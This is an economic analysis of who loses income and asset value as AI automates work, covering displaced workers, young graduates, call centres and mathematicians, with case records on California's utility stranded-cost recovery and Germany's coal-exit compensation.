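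The economist Bana compares workers from shrinking occupations with workers from shrinking industries and finds that those from shrinking occupations have considerably fewer opportunities to find similar pay. AI mostly threatens occupations, and a typist can't find the same work with another employer if it has disappeared in every industry.

Braxton and Taska attributed 45% of displaced workers' earnings losses to technological change, which they measured by how fast employers added computer and software requirements to job advertisements between 2007 and 2017. Losses were largest in occupations where these requirements had grown fastest, and this was driven by workers who left those occupations. This evidence concerns software that workers had to learn to use, so it may be a poor guide to the effects of software that does the work itself.

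Displacement studies also omit people who keep their work at lower pay and graduates who never get a first job. Some of the measured loss is unrelated to skill, because a displaced worker may also lose seniority, a union wage or an unusually generous employer.

### When automation makes a skill more valuable

Exposure does not determine whether a worker will gain or lose. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that 40 years ago seemed equally likely to be eliminated by computers. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled statements, while inventory clerks kept stock records and computed prices. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% and their employment has fallen by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% and their employment has grown by 175%.

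Their explanation is that a job is a bundle of tasks, some of which need special training (expert tasks) and some of which most workers could do (inexpert tasks). Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, so the remaining clerks spent more of their time on difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could were paid more. Scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing calculations that had required training, leaving workers to count stock and fill shelves. Many more people could do those tasks, and their entry pushed wages down.

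The two cases can have the same exposure score, as a made-up example shows. A translator finishes one document a day for $400, spending half the day translating and half formatting. If AI does the formatting, the translator can finish two documents a day and earns more than before as long as the price stays above $200 a document. That depends on how many more documents customers order and how many people can translate well. If AI does the translating instead, any office worker could do the remaining formatting for $150 a day. That worker can also finish two documents a day, so competition pushes the price towards $75 a document. AI does half of the original job in both cases, but in the second the translator no longer earns anything from years of study.

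In a similar example from MIT (2026) lecture slides, an occupation loses 25% of its tasks, and productivity rises whether those tasks are expert or inexpert. Employment rises and wages stay flat or fall if the lost tasks are expert, while wages rise and employment stays flat or falls if they are inexpert.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by the vocabulary needed to describe it, on the assumption that rare, specialised words indicate specialised knowledge. Occupations that required one standard deviation more expertise paid 16% to 31% more, even after controlling for education. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. Separately, losing tasks tended to lower both wages and employment.

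The same task can be skilled work in one job and a chore in another. Software that proofreads helps a professor, for whom proofreading is a chore, but hurts an editorial assistant, for whom it is a skill. Automation's effect on a job can also reverse over time. Autor and Thompson suggest that warehouse jobs, which inventory systems made less skilled, could become more technical, scarcer and better paid as robots take over the physical work.

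The framework helps to predict who will want restrictions on AI. If AI could do the expert part of a job in an unlicensed occupation, new people would come in and wages would drop. In a licensed occupation, the law would still require newcomers to have the old training, so the licence would become the main thing holding up existing members' pay. Members would then have more reason to defend licensing law, and to use it against AI, than they did when the work itself was hard to learn. But if AI takes over only the easy tasks, the same professionals may welcome it.

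All this assumes that some valuable work remains for people. Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which machines are better and cheaper at expert work generally, and then it would no longer matter which tasks AI took over first. Even in their milder scenario, the new expertise that technology creates usually goes to people other than those whose expertise it replaced. They write that radiologists whose diagnostic skills AI has surpassed probably won't become AI researchers.

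### Young workers

The best evidence on actual losses in the United States comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, based on how many of their tasks a GPT-4-class model could speed up. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the exposure scores probably understate what AI can do now.

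From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment across all ages rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread job loss.

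Firms had mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than laying them off. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose a job, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The adjustment didn't come through base pay either. Employment declines were largest where people used AI to do tasks outright. Where they used it mainly to assist their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

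Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that these are descriptive facts and don't prove that AI was the cause. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Without any controls, employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation, which makes the biggest difference, cuts that to 9.1 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8.0 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Perhaps young graduates were struggling for some other reason. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may also remove some of the effect of AI itself.

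Interest rates are a less convincing explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. On balance, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations, though by how much is uncertain.

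If so, the first realised losses have gone to people with a degree and little else. They have the longest careers over which to lose income and may still be paying for their training, but they have no workplace to organise in and no seniority to defend. Experienced workers, who have more political resources, have so far lost little that shows up in payroll data. What they have is an expected loss. (The data cover only full-time employees, so they can't show whether freelance rates have fallen.)

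### Call centres and their owners

Call centres are a harder test, because AI can now do much of their workers' jobs. In October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no other quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in line with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

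Revelio Labs also followed people who left call centres in those middle-income countries. Of those who moved to another job, only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay, so their skills transferred fairly easily but often lost some of their value.

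The losses are uneven. In the Philippines, outsourcing companies employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, and the industry was still growing (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). That industry includes much more than call centres, so it can grow even if call-centre work declines worldwide. AI may even bring jobs to such countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that trading labour across borders is easier "when language can be traded more seamlessly".

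None of this shows that the owners of call centres have lost money. A company that replaces half of its staff with software and keeps its clients can become more valuable. TP, one of the largest operators, is aiming to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and cost cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, a competitor, has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. But if every operator can make the same savings, competition will force them to pass most of the savings on to clients, and some clients will stop using an operator at all. Both figures are about costs, so they are weak evidence of whether the companies are gaining or losing value.

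Write-downs, resale prices and share prices would be better evidence than headcount, which doesn't measure losses in asset value. A call centre's desks and computers are worth nearly as much to another business, so its most specific assets are probably its contracts and trained staff. A film studio can rent out a sound stage only if other people are still filming. For a software vendor, AI could make a substitute cheap to write, which can destroy the value of code that still works. The vendor's share price should fall as soon as investors expect this, but it may also fall because of higher interest rates or bad management.

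### Mathematicians

In 2026, research mathematicians quickly learned that AI could do work they had trained for years to do. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. In the survey, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems on 6 October.

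The informal survey spread through departmental mailing lists and group chats, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Respondents still had their positions, so it recorded expectations, but these resemble the fall in the price of a licence before any competitor has arrived. One respondent feared that a university administrator would compare $2,000 of AI use with a $40,000-a-year postdoc and choose the cheaper. Another thought it equally plausible that AI would increase the demand for mathematicians.

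Several answers weren't about income. One respondent might leave because doing mathematics with as much AI as possible was less enjoyable, and another felt that their pre-AI papers were "cheapened". A mathematician who moves to a bank may well earn more, in which case they have no stranded earnings, but they can still have good reasons to dislike what AI is doing to mathematics.

### Whether the most exposed are the least able to adapt

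On average they aren't. Manning and Aguirre scored 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the American workforce, on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. The score combines four measures with equal weight:

- **Savings:** the median worker's net liquid wealth, which leaves out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracts unsecured debt.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
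- **Location:** how densely packed with jobs the places are where its workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre then ranked the occupations from 0 to 100, so workers in an occupation that scores 75 are typically better placed than 75% of American workers.

The correlation between this score and AI exposure was 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, were in the least adaptable quarter. If exposure and adaptability had been unrelated, about 9.3 million workers would have been in both quarters.

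| Occupation | AI exposure | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Information security analysts | 54% | 97 | 179,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Court, municipal and licence clerks | 58% | 11 | 170,000 |

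Programmers and accountants ranked in the middle of the exposed occupations despite their high savings, because their skills were relatively specialised or their workforce was older.

Exposure had a correlation of 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with transferable skills, the component closest to asset specificity, so the average is less reassuring about skills than about money. The skills component also measures only whether a worker could do another job, not what that job pays, so it would not capture the loss to a lawyer whose other options paid half as much. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that workers whose skills now look transferable could have far fewer options if AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations at once. A translator who became an editor, for example, would still be exposed to AI.

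A professional with $300,000 in savings can get through a year without work, and can also pay for a lawsuit or donate to a campaign. So the people best able to cope with a loss from AI may also be the best able to fight automation, and they often have more income to lose. A secretary with no savings could suffer more from a smaller loss and have less means to resist it.

Some of the most vulnerable workers, however, belong to unions. The places with the largest shares of exposed and poorly placed workers were mostly college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. In the United States, 29.6% of state government employees and 37.8% of local government employees are union members, against 8.7% of office and administrative workers overall. Manning and Aguirre left union membership out of their index, but a unionised court clerk may have a better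 chance of delaying AI than a much richer web designer without a union.

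## Case record: electric utilities and the recovery of stranded costs

American electric utilities in the 1990s had far more political resources than most workers whom AI now threatens, and they faced losses that could have wiped out most of their shareholders' money. In California, they accepted competition in return for a law that let them recover those losses from customers.

Until then, a private utility usually had the sole right to supply the homes and businesses in its area. In return, it had to serve all of them at prices that a state commission set to cover its costs and give its investors a reasonable profit. Paying off a power station this way could take 30 years.

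### How the costs became stranded

The arrangement worked as long as customers could not buy power from anyone else. By the 1990s natural gas had become cheap, and a new kind of gas turbine that reuses its waste heat could generate electricity economically in much smaller plants than coal or nuclear power required. *Electric Utilities* (Cohen 1998), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, explains that analysts expected competition to lower prices in many parts of the country. Customers who could switch would pay only the new market price, and their old utility would still have its plants to pay off.

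Utilities also had expensive contracts. A 1978 federal law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, made them buy power from small independent generators at the price the utility would otherwise have spent. Each state estimated that price, and some assumed that oil would cost as much as $100 a barrel, though in 1998 it cost less than $15. According to *Retrospective Report on California's Electricity Crisis* (Cohen, Peck and colleagues, 2002; a different Cohen), California offered generators contracts of 15 to 30 years based on such forecasts, and so many signed up that the state commission withdrew the offer after less than two years. California's household electricity rates went from ninth lowest in the country in 1980 to seventh highest by 1990.

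The remaining losses were mostly "regulatory assets", past expenses that a commission had promised to let a utility collect later. Nationally, plants, contracts and regulatory assets each made up about a third of the total.

Estimates of total stranded costs ran from $10 billion to $500 billion, though most fell between $100 billion and $200 billion. *Moody's Frowns at Stranded Costs* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1995) reported that the credit rating agency Moody's thought $135 billion most likely. The whole industry had only about $165 billion of shareholders' equity at the time. The estimates tended to suit whoever made them. The utility Niagara Mohawk put the figure as high as $200 billion, while the association of publicly owned utilities put it at $10 billion to $20 billion.

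Estimates of stranded costs also depended on whether the estimator subtracted gains. An old dam that customers had already paid off could earn more in a free market than a utility commission had allowed. The consultancy Resource Data International counted $202 billion of above-market costs, including $86 billion for nuclear plants, but Cohen gives its net estimate as $122 billion.

### California's bargain

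The California Legislature's *AB 1890* (1996), which passed unanimously, opened the state's electricity supply to competition. It let utilities recover the costs of plants and contracts that were in their approved rates in December 1995 but that market prices might no longer cover. Utilities had to subtract from those costs the gains on any plants worth more than their book value.

The law froze most rates at their 10 June 1996 level until the utility had recovered its stranded costs or until 31 March 2002, whichever came first. Utilities had to recover most of these costs by the end of 2001, four years after competition was due to begin. They bore any costs still unrecovered when the freeze ended.

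A made-up example shows how a frozen rate could pay off an old plant. A utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year at a frozen rate of 10 cents each. Running the wires and sending out bills costs 4 cents, and buying power on the open market costs 3 cents, which leaves 3 cents, or $30 million a year, toward its stranded cost. The utility still had $150 million to recover on a plant it sold for $40 million, so its stranded cost is $110 million. Ignoring interest, it recovers this in three years and eight months.

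| Market price of power | Left over per kilowatt-hour | Left over per year | Result after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 3 cents | $30 million | All $110 million recovered |
| 5 cents | 1 cent | $10 million | $40 million recovered |
| 8 cents | −2 cents | −$20 million | Nothing recovered, $80 million of new losses |

Customers couldn't avoid the 3 cents by switching supplier, because it was a separate "competition transition charge" that they owed the old utility no matter who sold them power. If a rival offered power at 2.5 cents, the customer would pay 2.5 + 4 + 3 = 9.5 cents and save half a cent. Without the charge, the customer would have saved 3.5 cents. A town couldn't avoid the charge by setting up its own electric company either, but the law exempted some irrigation districts and some factories that generated their own power.

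*Provisions of AB 1890*, a summary from the federal Energy Information Administration, argues that the charge wasn't an additional cost because customers were already repaying these investments through their bills. The charge didn't raise anyone's rates, but without it the example utility's customers would have paid 7 cents. Few of them were likely to protest about losing a price cut they had never received.

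Small customers got a visible 10% rate cut, which the utilities financed with bonds. A utility sold investors the right to collect a fixed charge from households and small businesses over about ten years. The law made this right a form of property, barred the commission from reducing it, and pledged that the state would not alter it until the bondholders were repaid. The three largest utilities applied to issue $7.4 billion of these bonds, against claimed stranded costs of more than $28 billion, as Hall reports in *Securitization and Stranded Cost Recovery*. Because the bonds were safe, they carried low interest, and the commission expected customers to save up to $970 million in present value. Opponents called them "nuclear mistake bonds". Small customers had to keep paying the charge after the rate freeze ended, so much of their 10% cut was a loan that they repaid through later bills.

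Other groups had a share in the bargain, which Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Something for Everyone* (1996) itemised:

- **Utilities** got strong assurances that they could recover $20 billion to $30 billion over four years.
- **Large customers** got early access to competing suppliers, a shorter recovery period and some exemptions from the charge.
- **Independent generators** kept their existing contracts, and utilities had to give financial support to both new and existing projects.
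- **Unions** got worker retraining and severance included in stranded costs, and two years of protection at plants that changed hands.

The California Legislature also let utilities recover the cost of early retirement and of helping workers find new jobs. Utilities could collect these costs until the end of 2006, five years after most other recovery had to stop, but not for company officers or senior supervisors. The two years of protection came from a rule that a utility selling a plant had to contract to operate it for the buyer. This gave existing staff a chance of staying on, although the buyer could still close the plant. At least five other states let utilities recover employee costs, which were small compared with the costs of plants and contracts.

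### Whether shareholders had a right to recovery

Utilities argued that they had a bargain with their regulators, which lawyers call the regulatory compact, to serve everyone at controlled prices in exchange for recovering their investments. According to *Who Should Pay Transition Costs?* (Baxter, Hirst and Hadley, 1997), the economists Baumol, Joskow and Kahn defended full recovery on this basis. The three economists pointed out that regulators had approved most of the investments and had ordered some of them. They also argued that shareholders' allowed profits had never included payment for the risk that government would change the rules.

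Such a payment would have been large. If there were a 5% chance each year that competition would destroy half the value of a utility's plants, investors would need roughly 2.5 percentage points a year on top of a normal return. Kolbe and Tye, who also supported recovery, doubted that commissions had made such a calculation for each company. The president's Council of Economic Advisers added that an unregulated company bears the risk of losses but keeps any unexpectedly high profits. A regulated utility exposed to competition would bear the losses without having had the chance of those profits.

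Critics denied that there had been any such bargain. Rose's *An Economic and Legal Perspective on Electric Utility Transition Costs* (1996) was one of the most thorough critiques. In Baxter and colleagues' summary, Rose argued that a utility had only a revocable privilege to serve its territory, and that customers had no duty to keep buying from it unless they had signed a contract. Navarro objected that full recovery would reward bad management and protect high-cost producers from more efficient ones. Bradford calculated that shareholders in 81 utilities had earned an average of 13.3% a year from 1977 to 1991, compared with 13.2% at unregulated industrial companies, even though utility shares were less risky than the market as a whole.

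Shareholders may have been lucky, so Bradford's comparison doesn't prove that they had been paid for this particular risk. But California's record makes the utilities' case look weaker. According to Cohen and colleagues, the utilities' return on equity there was around 14% to 15% through the 1980s, and for most of the decade it was higher than the commission had authorised. The limit on their profits, which is central to the Council's argument, therefore wasn't very tight. Commissions around the country had also refused to let utilities charge customers for some construction costs in the 1980s, which should have warned investors that recovery wasn't guaranteed.

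The utilities had a stronger case for recovering costs that government had forced on them. When California tried to make them sign another round of expensive contracts with independent generators, they appealed to the federal regulator and won. They had more choice about building nuclear plants, so Cohen finds the case for reimbursing those costs weaker. A commission could have treated the two kinds of cost differently, or let utilities recover an investment without the profit on it. For one nuclear plant that Baxter and colleagues discuss, full recovery came to 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 7 cents without a return to shareholders and 4.9 cents without either that return or interest to lenders. AB 1890 gave utilities the opportunity to recover both the costs government had imposed and their nuclear investments.

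Critics and defenders of recovery also disagreed about whether it would harm competition. Critics feared that utilities would use the money to buy other plants or to pay for advertising that kept newcomers out. Defenders feared that, without recovery, investors who had lost money would charge more to finance the next power station. Cohen finds neither argument well supported and considers recovery mostly a question of fairness, although the method of collection does affect competition. For example, a fee that only departing customers pay forces a new supplier to undercut the old utility by more than the fee. California's charge fell on nearly everyone, so it did less to protect the old utilities from rivals.

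### The federal test

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission applied a narrower rule to wholesale customers, such as a town that buys power from a large utility and resells it to residents. Order 888, issued in 1996, required utilities to open their transmission lines to competing sellers. A utility that lost a wholesale customer as a direct result could recover all of its stranded cost, but only if it had a "reasonable expectation" of continuing to serve that customer after the contract ended.

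Suppose a town pays $10 million a year for power that would sell for $7 million on the open market. If the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the town for another three years, the town owes it $9 million, less a discount for early payment. Hall describes the utility's burden of proof as heavy. If the contract had a clause on giving notice to leave, the commission presumed that the utility could not reasonably have expected to keep the customer, unless the utility showed otherwise.

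This presumption gives some weight to Boyd's point that utilities wrote protections into their contracts when they wanted them. But the test is open to Kaplow's charge of circularity, because what a utility could reasonably expect depended partly on what regulators had allowed in the past.

### What happened afterwards

At first the plan worked very well for the utilities. Buyers paid 1.86 times book value for the power stations that Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) sold, 2.65 times for Southern California Edison's and 3.78 times for San Diego Gas & Electric's, according to Cohen and colleagues. These plants weren't stranded assets, and the gains from selling them reduced the amount that customers had to cover for nuclear plants and contracts.

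The California Public Utilities Commission later calculated that PG&E had received $2.9 billion from bonds and more than $9 billion from the frozen rates and other transition revenue. Southern California Edison had received $2.5 billion and more than $7 billion from the same sources. Including smaller sums for San Diego Gas & Electric, the total was about $23 billion. Cohen and colleagues estimated the state's stranded costs at $28 billion to $30 billion.

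In the summer of 2000, wholesale prices soared. PG&E and Edison had to buy power for more than they could charge for it, like the example utility in the last row of the table. PG&E's uncollected power costs grew from about zero at the end of May to more than $3.4 billion at the end of October. By February 2001, PG&E had defaulted on $437 million of short-term debt. From 1998 to September 2000, PG&E had passed $3.9 billion to its parent company through dividends and share repurchases, more than its uncollected costs at the end of October.

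Stranded-cost recovery didn't cause the rise in wholesale prices. Cohen and colleagues discuss growing demand, limited capacity, higher production costs and the market power of sellers. They also criticise the state for steering utilities into buying all their power on short-term markets, when companies with such long-lived investments normally rely on long contracts. The rate freeze determined who would bear the first losses, and it gave customers little reason to use less electricity as it became scarce. The recovery plan depended on market prices staying well below the 1996 rates. Cohen and colleagues report that nobody questioned this assumption in the planning documents, the hearings or the law itself, which PG&E had told its shareholders it "developed".

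### Why the utilities did so well

Utilities could delay the reform. New Hampshire's commission tried to give the least relief to the companies with the highest rates because it thought they should have seen competition coming. One of them sued, a federal court temporarily blocked the plan, and the commission suspended it. Massachusetts regulators decided that utilities had no clear legal right to recovery but allowed it anyway, partly because lawsuits would have delayed competition. A trial of customer choice that Michigan ordered in 1994 still hadn't started three years later. Baxter and colleagues concluded that a new market would be very hard to set up without the utilities' support, and predicted that most utilities would recover most of their costs. As the Massachusetts decision shows, the merits of the utilities' claims can't fully explain why they were allowed to recover costs.

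Most AI-exposed workers have no such hold over AI companies, except members of licensed professions, whose work the law reserves for them. Lawyers and doctors could also argue that the state made them train for years before they could practise, much as it made utilities sign contracts. But few have had a regulator limit their income, so most can't say they gave up high profits in exchange for security.

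The utilities' losses were also easy to document. Commissions had approved each plant and contract, and the sale of a plant showed its market value. This fits the prediction that governments compensate documented property before skill, which leaves no such record.

California could also collect the money through bills that customers already had to pay, so legislators didn't need to raise a tax or find room in the state budget. The bonds then turned a promise of future payments into cash and legally protected property, which avoided much of the commitment problem that makes losers distrust such promises. A levy on AI services could raise money for displaced workers, but it would be a new and visible charge, and many of the companies paying it would have no previous obligation to those workers.

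Utility workers are the closest comparison for people whose skills AI may devalue. They were unionized and faced the same reform as their industry's shareholders. The law measured the shareholders' loss by the fall in the value of their assets and gave them a chance to recover all of it. It paid for workers' severance and retraining but did not measure how much value their skills had lost. This may be partly because workers lost less, since many plants kept running under new owners. Workers received even this limited help through employers that could add the cost to customers' bills, and a freelance translator has no such employer.

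## Case record: coal companies, miners and coal regions

California let its utilities recover the cost of plants that competition had devalued. In 2018 Germany wanted to close coal plants that their owners planned to keep running. It eventually promised €4.35 billion to two companies and about nine times as much to the regions where they mined.

Coal generated 28% of Germany's electricity in 2019. Two-thirds of that came from lignite, a soft brown coal that isn't worth moving far, so power companies burn it next to the mine. If the power station closes, the mine has no other customer, so both are highly specific assets. Germany's last hard coal mines closed in 2018, and its hard coal power stations import their fuel.

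### The coal commission

The government had already tried to act without the industry's consent. In March 2015 the economy ministry proposed a fee on power stations more than 20 years old. As Kędzierski (2022) recounts in *Germany bids farewell to coal*, 15,000 trade unionists demonstrated in Berlin the next month and the ministry dropped the proposal. Instead, it paid the owners of some lignite plants to keep them on standby for four years and then close them.

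In June 2018 the German government appointed a commission with 28 voting members to plan the country's exit from coal. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's coal exit commission* lists environmental campaigners, scientists, business associations, three trade union leaders and local officials from mining areas among the members. Two of the four chairs were former premiers of Saxony and Brandenburg, both lignite-mining states. The main lignite companies, RWE in the Rhineland and LEAG in the east, had no seats, but the utilities' association did. Decisions needed a two-thirds majority, though in practice the members sought a compromise everyone could accept.

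The companies mainly wanted money. RWE asked for at least €1.2 billion per gigawatt of capacity. Wynn (2019) calculated in *RWE’s coal phaseout compensation demands defy market prices* that this would come to €19 billion for all its coal plants. The mining union wanted a guarantee that no coal worker would be left without support. LEAG paid up to 50% more than the average wage in Saxony and Brandenburg, and a worker earning that much would lose a third of their pay by moving to a job at the average wage.

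The eastern premiers demanded a plan for their regions before anyone discussed an end date, and wanted closures to start in the richer Rhineland. They estimated that they needed €60 billion, while Berlin had initially offered several billion. Supporters of a fast exit wanted to end coal by 2030, but the premiers wanted to keep it until the mid-2040s. In January 2019 the commission voted 27 to 1 to end it by 2038 at the latest. Hannelore Wodtke, a councillor from the mining town of Welzow, cast the vote against.

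Fear of the far right strengthened the premiers' position. Hermwille and Kiyar (2022), in *Late and expensive*, conclude that help for coal regions became the dominant aim because unions, industry and state governments supported it, as did major parties that feared a populist surge. The commission only had to meet climate targets dating from 2010, which left room for a late exit date. Alternative for Germany (AfD) was the only major party to reject the coal exit altogether, and Saxony and Brandenburg were due to vote in September 2019. In a survey that January, 61% of people in the eastern lignite states opposed a rapid exit, while 59% of all Germans supported one.

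Lusatia, LEAG's main mining region, lost an estimated 180,000 industrial jobs after reunification, 70,000 of them because lignite mines closed. By 2018 LEAG employed only 8,300 people there, but many more voters remembered the job losses of the 1990s and expected a repeat.

Despite the concessions, the AfD won 12 of Lusatia's 19 constituencies that September. This doesn't show that coal caused the result, because the party was strong across eastern Germany, and nobody knows how it would have done if the exit had been faster or the region had received less. But the premiers only needed other politicians to believe that coal might decide votes.

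### Firms, workers and regions

Litz, Graichen and Peter (2019) estimated in *The German Coal Commission* how much the commission's proposals would cost the federal budget up to 2038. These are early estimates, not money anyone has received.

| Recipient or purpose | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Coal regions | €40 billion |
| Electricity customers, for higher prices | €16–32 billion |
| Power plant operators | €5–10 billion |
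| Coal workers | €5–7 billion |
| Cancelling surplus emission permits | €3–4 billion |
| Total | €69–93 billion |

The regions were to get €14 billion for projects that the states would choose and €26 billion in direct federal investment. Much of it was for things like railways and research institutes, which may do little for a 55-year-old excavator driver. A poor region like Lusatia would also have received some of the money anyway. The commission had no budget limit, and participants say the annual sum for the regions rose from €1 billion to €2 billion on the last day of negotiations.

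Workers did better than the earlier prediction about documented property and skill suggests. Their estimated share was in the same range as the companies', and the commission recommended retraining, payments for people close to retirement, and a ban on mass redundancies. It helped that coal workers had a powerful union and that their losses were easy to document from payrolls and closure dates.

How the companies were organised seems to have mattered more than the type of asset they owned. The government negotiated directly with RWE and LEAG but made owners of hard coal plants bid against one another for closure payments. The maximum payment fell over time, and owners who held out too long could be forced to close without compensation. Kędzierski reports an average payment of €66,300 per megawatt in the first auction. RWE was due €2.6 billion for closing 5.7 gigawatts by the end of 2029,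 or about €456,000 per megawatt. LEAG was due €1.75 billion for closing 2.8 gigawatts, or about €625,000 per megawatt.

This difference was partly justified, because an auction wouldn't have worked well with two large bidders and closing a lignite plant early also disrupts a mine. More than fifty local authorities with stakes in hard coal plants protested, and several states threatened to veto the law, but they won only modest improvements.

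### How to estimate a profit that nobody will earn

The profit a plant loses by closing early is the revenue it would have earned by staying open, minus the costs it avoids by closing. Estimates of this profit depend heavily on the assumptions used.

A hypothetical plant generates 3 million megawatt-hours a year and sells them for €45 each. Fuel and other running costs come to €5 per megawatt-hour. The plant emits 1.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a typical rate for older lignite plants, so permits at €25 a tonne add €30. That leaves €10 per megawatt-hour, or €30 million a year. Staffing and maintaining the plant and its share of the mine costs another €15 million a year, which the owner could save by closing.

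| Fixed costs saved by closing | Years of lost operation | Permit price | Forgone profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | €25 | €150 million |
| €15 million a year | 5 | €25 | €75 million |
| €15 million a year | 3 | €25 | €45 million |
| €15 million a year | 3 | €30 | None, because the plant would lose €3 million a year |

The government at first kept its method secret. Greenpeace obtained the formula through an information request and commissioned an analysis from the energy think tank Ember. Ember's *Germany’s flawed assumptions behind €4.4bn lignite compensation* (2021) objected to three assumptions, which resemble those in the example. The economy ministry had used power and permit prices from 2017 to 2019, assumed that closing early would save no fixed costs, and counted four to five years of lost profit. The €4.35 billion would have fallen to €2.6 billion with 2020 prices, €2.1 billion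 with some savings in fixed costs, or €2.8 billion with three years of lost profit. With all three changes, it would have fallen to €343 million.

The Öko-Institut, a research institute that has advised the government, was less critical of the payments. In *Assessment of the planned compensation payments for decommissioning German lignite power plants*, Matthes, Hermann and Mendelevitch (2020) proposed calculating each payment from market prices shortly before the plant closed, plus the documented cost of replanning the mine. By this method, at early 2020 prices, LEAG would receive about €1 billion too much. RWE would receive €0.9 billion too much if its replanning costs were €1 billion, but its whole payment could be justified if they were €2 billion. Matthes was not simply an opponent of the deal, since he had sat on the coal commission and voted on its report.

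Prices then moved in the companies' favour. The average German wholesale power price rose from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022, as Russia cut gas supplies and invaded Ukraine. Carbon permits also rose, from €25 to €81 a tonne, but this would have added much less to an old lignite plant's costs than the higher power price added to its revenue. On the information available in 2020, the critics were right that the government's assumptions were generous. Their warning that prices were too volatile for a fixed sum held up best. Their formula would have raised or lowered payments as prices changed.

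Germany paid for lost future profits, whereas California had let utilities recover past costs. RWE told the government that it would have fully written off 14 of its 16 lignite units by their scheduled closing dates. Under California's approach, those 14 units would have had almost no stranded cost. But an old plant can still earn more than it costs to run (a quasi-rent), and its owner loses that income when the plant closes.

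### What Vattenfall's sale implied

Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, gave LEAG's plants and mines to Czech investors in 2016 and, according to Wynn, added €1 billion in cash towards land restoration estimated to cost €1.4 billion. If the buyers expected only to break even, they valued 7.6 gigawatts of power stations and five mines at about €0.4 billion. Four years later the German government promised them more than four times that amount for closing 2.8 gigawatts.

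The comparison makes the payment look very generous, but 2016 was a bad year to sell. Matthes and colleagues show that lignite plants' earnings collapsed that year and recovered by 2018. Vattenfall may also have accepted a poor price to get out of coal.

The sale is better evidence about fairness than about the plants' value in 2020. The buyers knew that climate policy might close the plants, and the low price presumably reflected this. Full compensation would then compensate them twice for that risk, as it would compensate the buyer of the $500,000 licence twice. Vattenfall had planned to close LEAG's Jänschwalde plant around the end of the 2020s, when the law now requires it to close. LEAG answers that in 2017 it adopted a plan to run the plant for much longer. But a company's plans are poor evidence of what it has lost if it can increase its compensation by announcing a longer life for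 a plant.

Kędzierski cites media reports that LEAG was willing to close plants sooner but the eastern premiers blocked the earlier closures. If so, part of the payment may have been meant to secure the premiers' consent.

### The threat of arbitration

The government also wanted to avoid being sued. The Energy Charter Treaty, which dates from the 1990s, lets foreign energy investors take governments to private arbitration tribunals. Vattenfall had used it after Germany accelerated its exit from nuclear power, and the case lasted nine years before Germany agreed to pay the company more than €1.4 billion in a settlement.

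LEAG's owners were based in the Czech Republic and Jersey, so they could have sued too. RWE is German and would have needed to go through a foreign subsidiary. *Coal ransom*, a briefing by PowerShift, which campaigns against the treaty, quotes a 2019 ministry assessment that closing the plants by regulation would probably increase the risk of lawsuits. The government instead chose a contract in which both companies gave up their right to sue. When asked about the compensation, the ministry said the waiver had "certainly played a role" but wasn't the only deciding factor.

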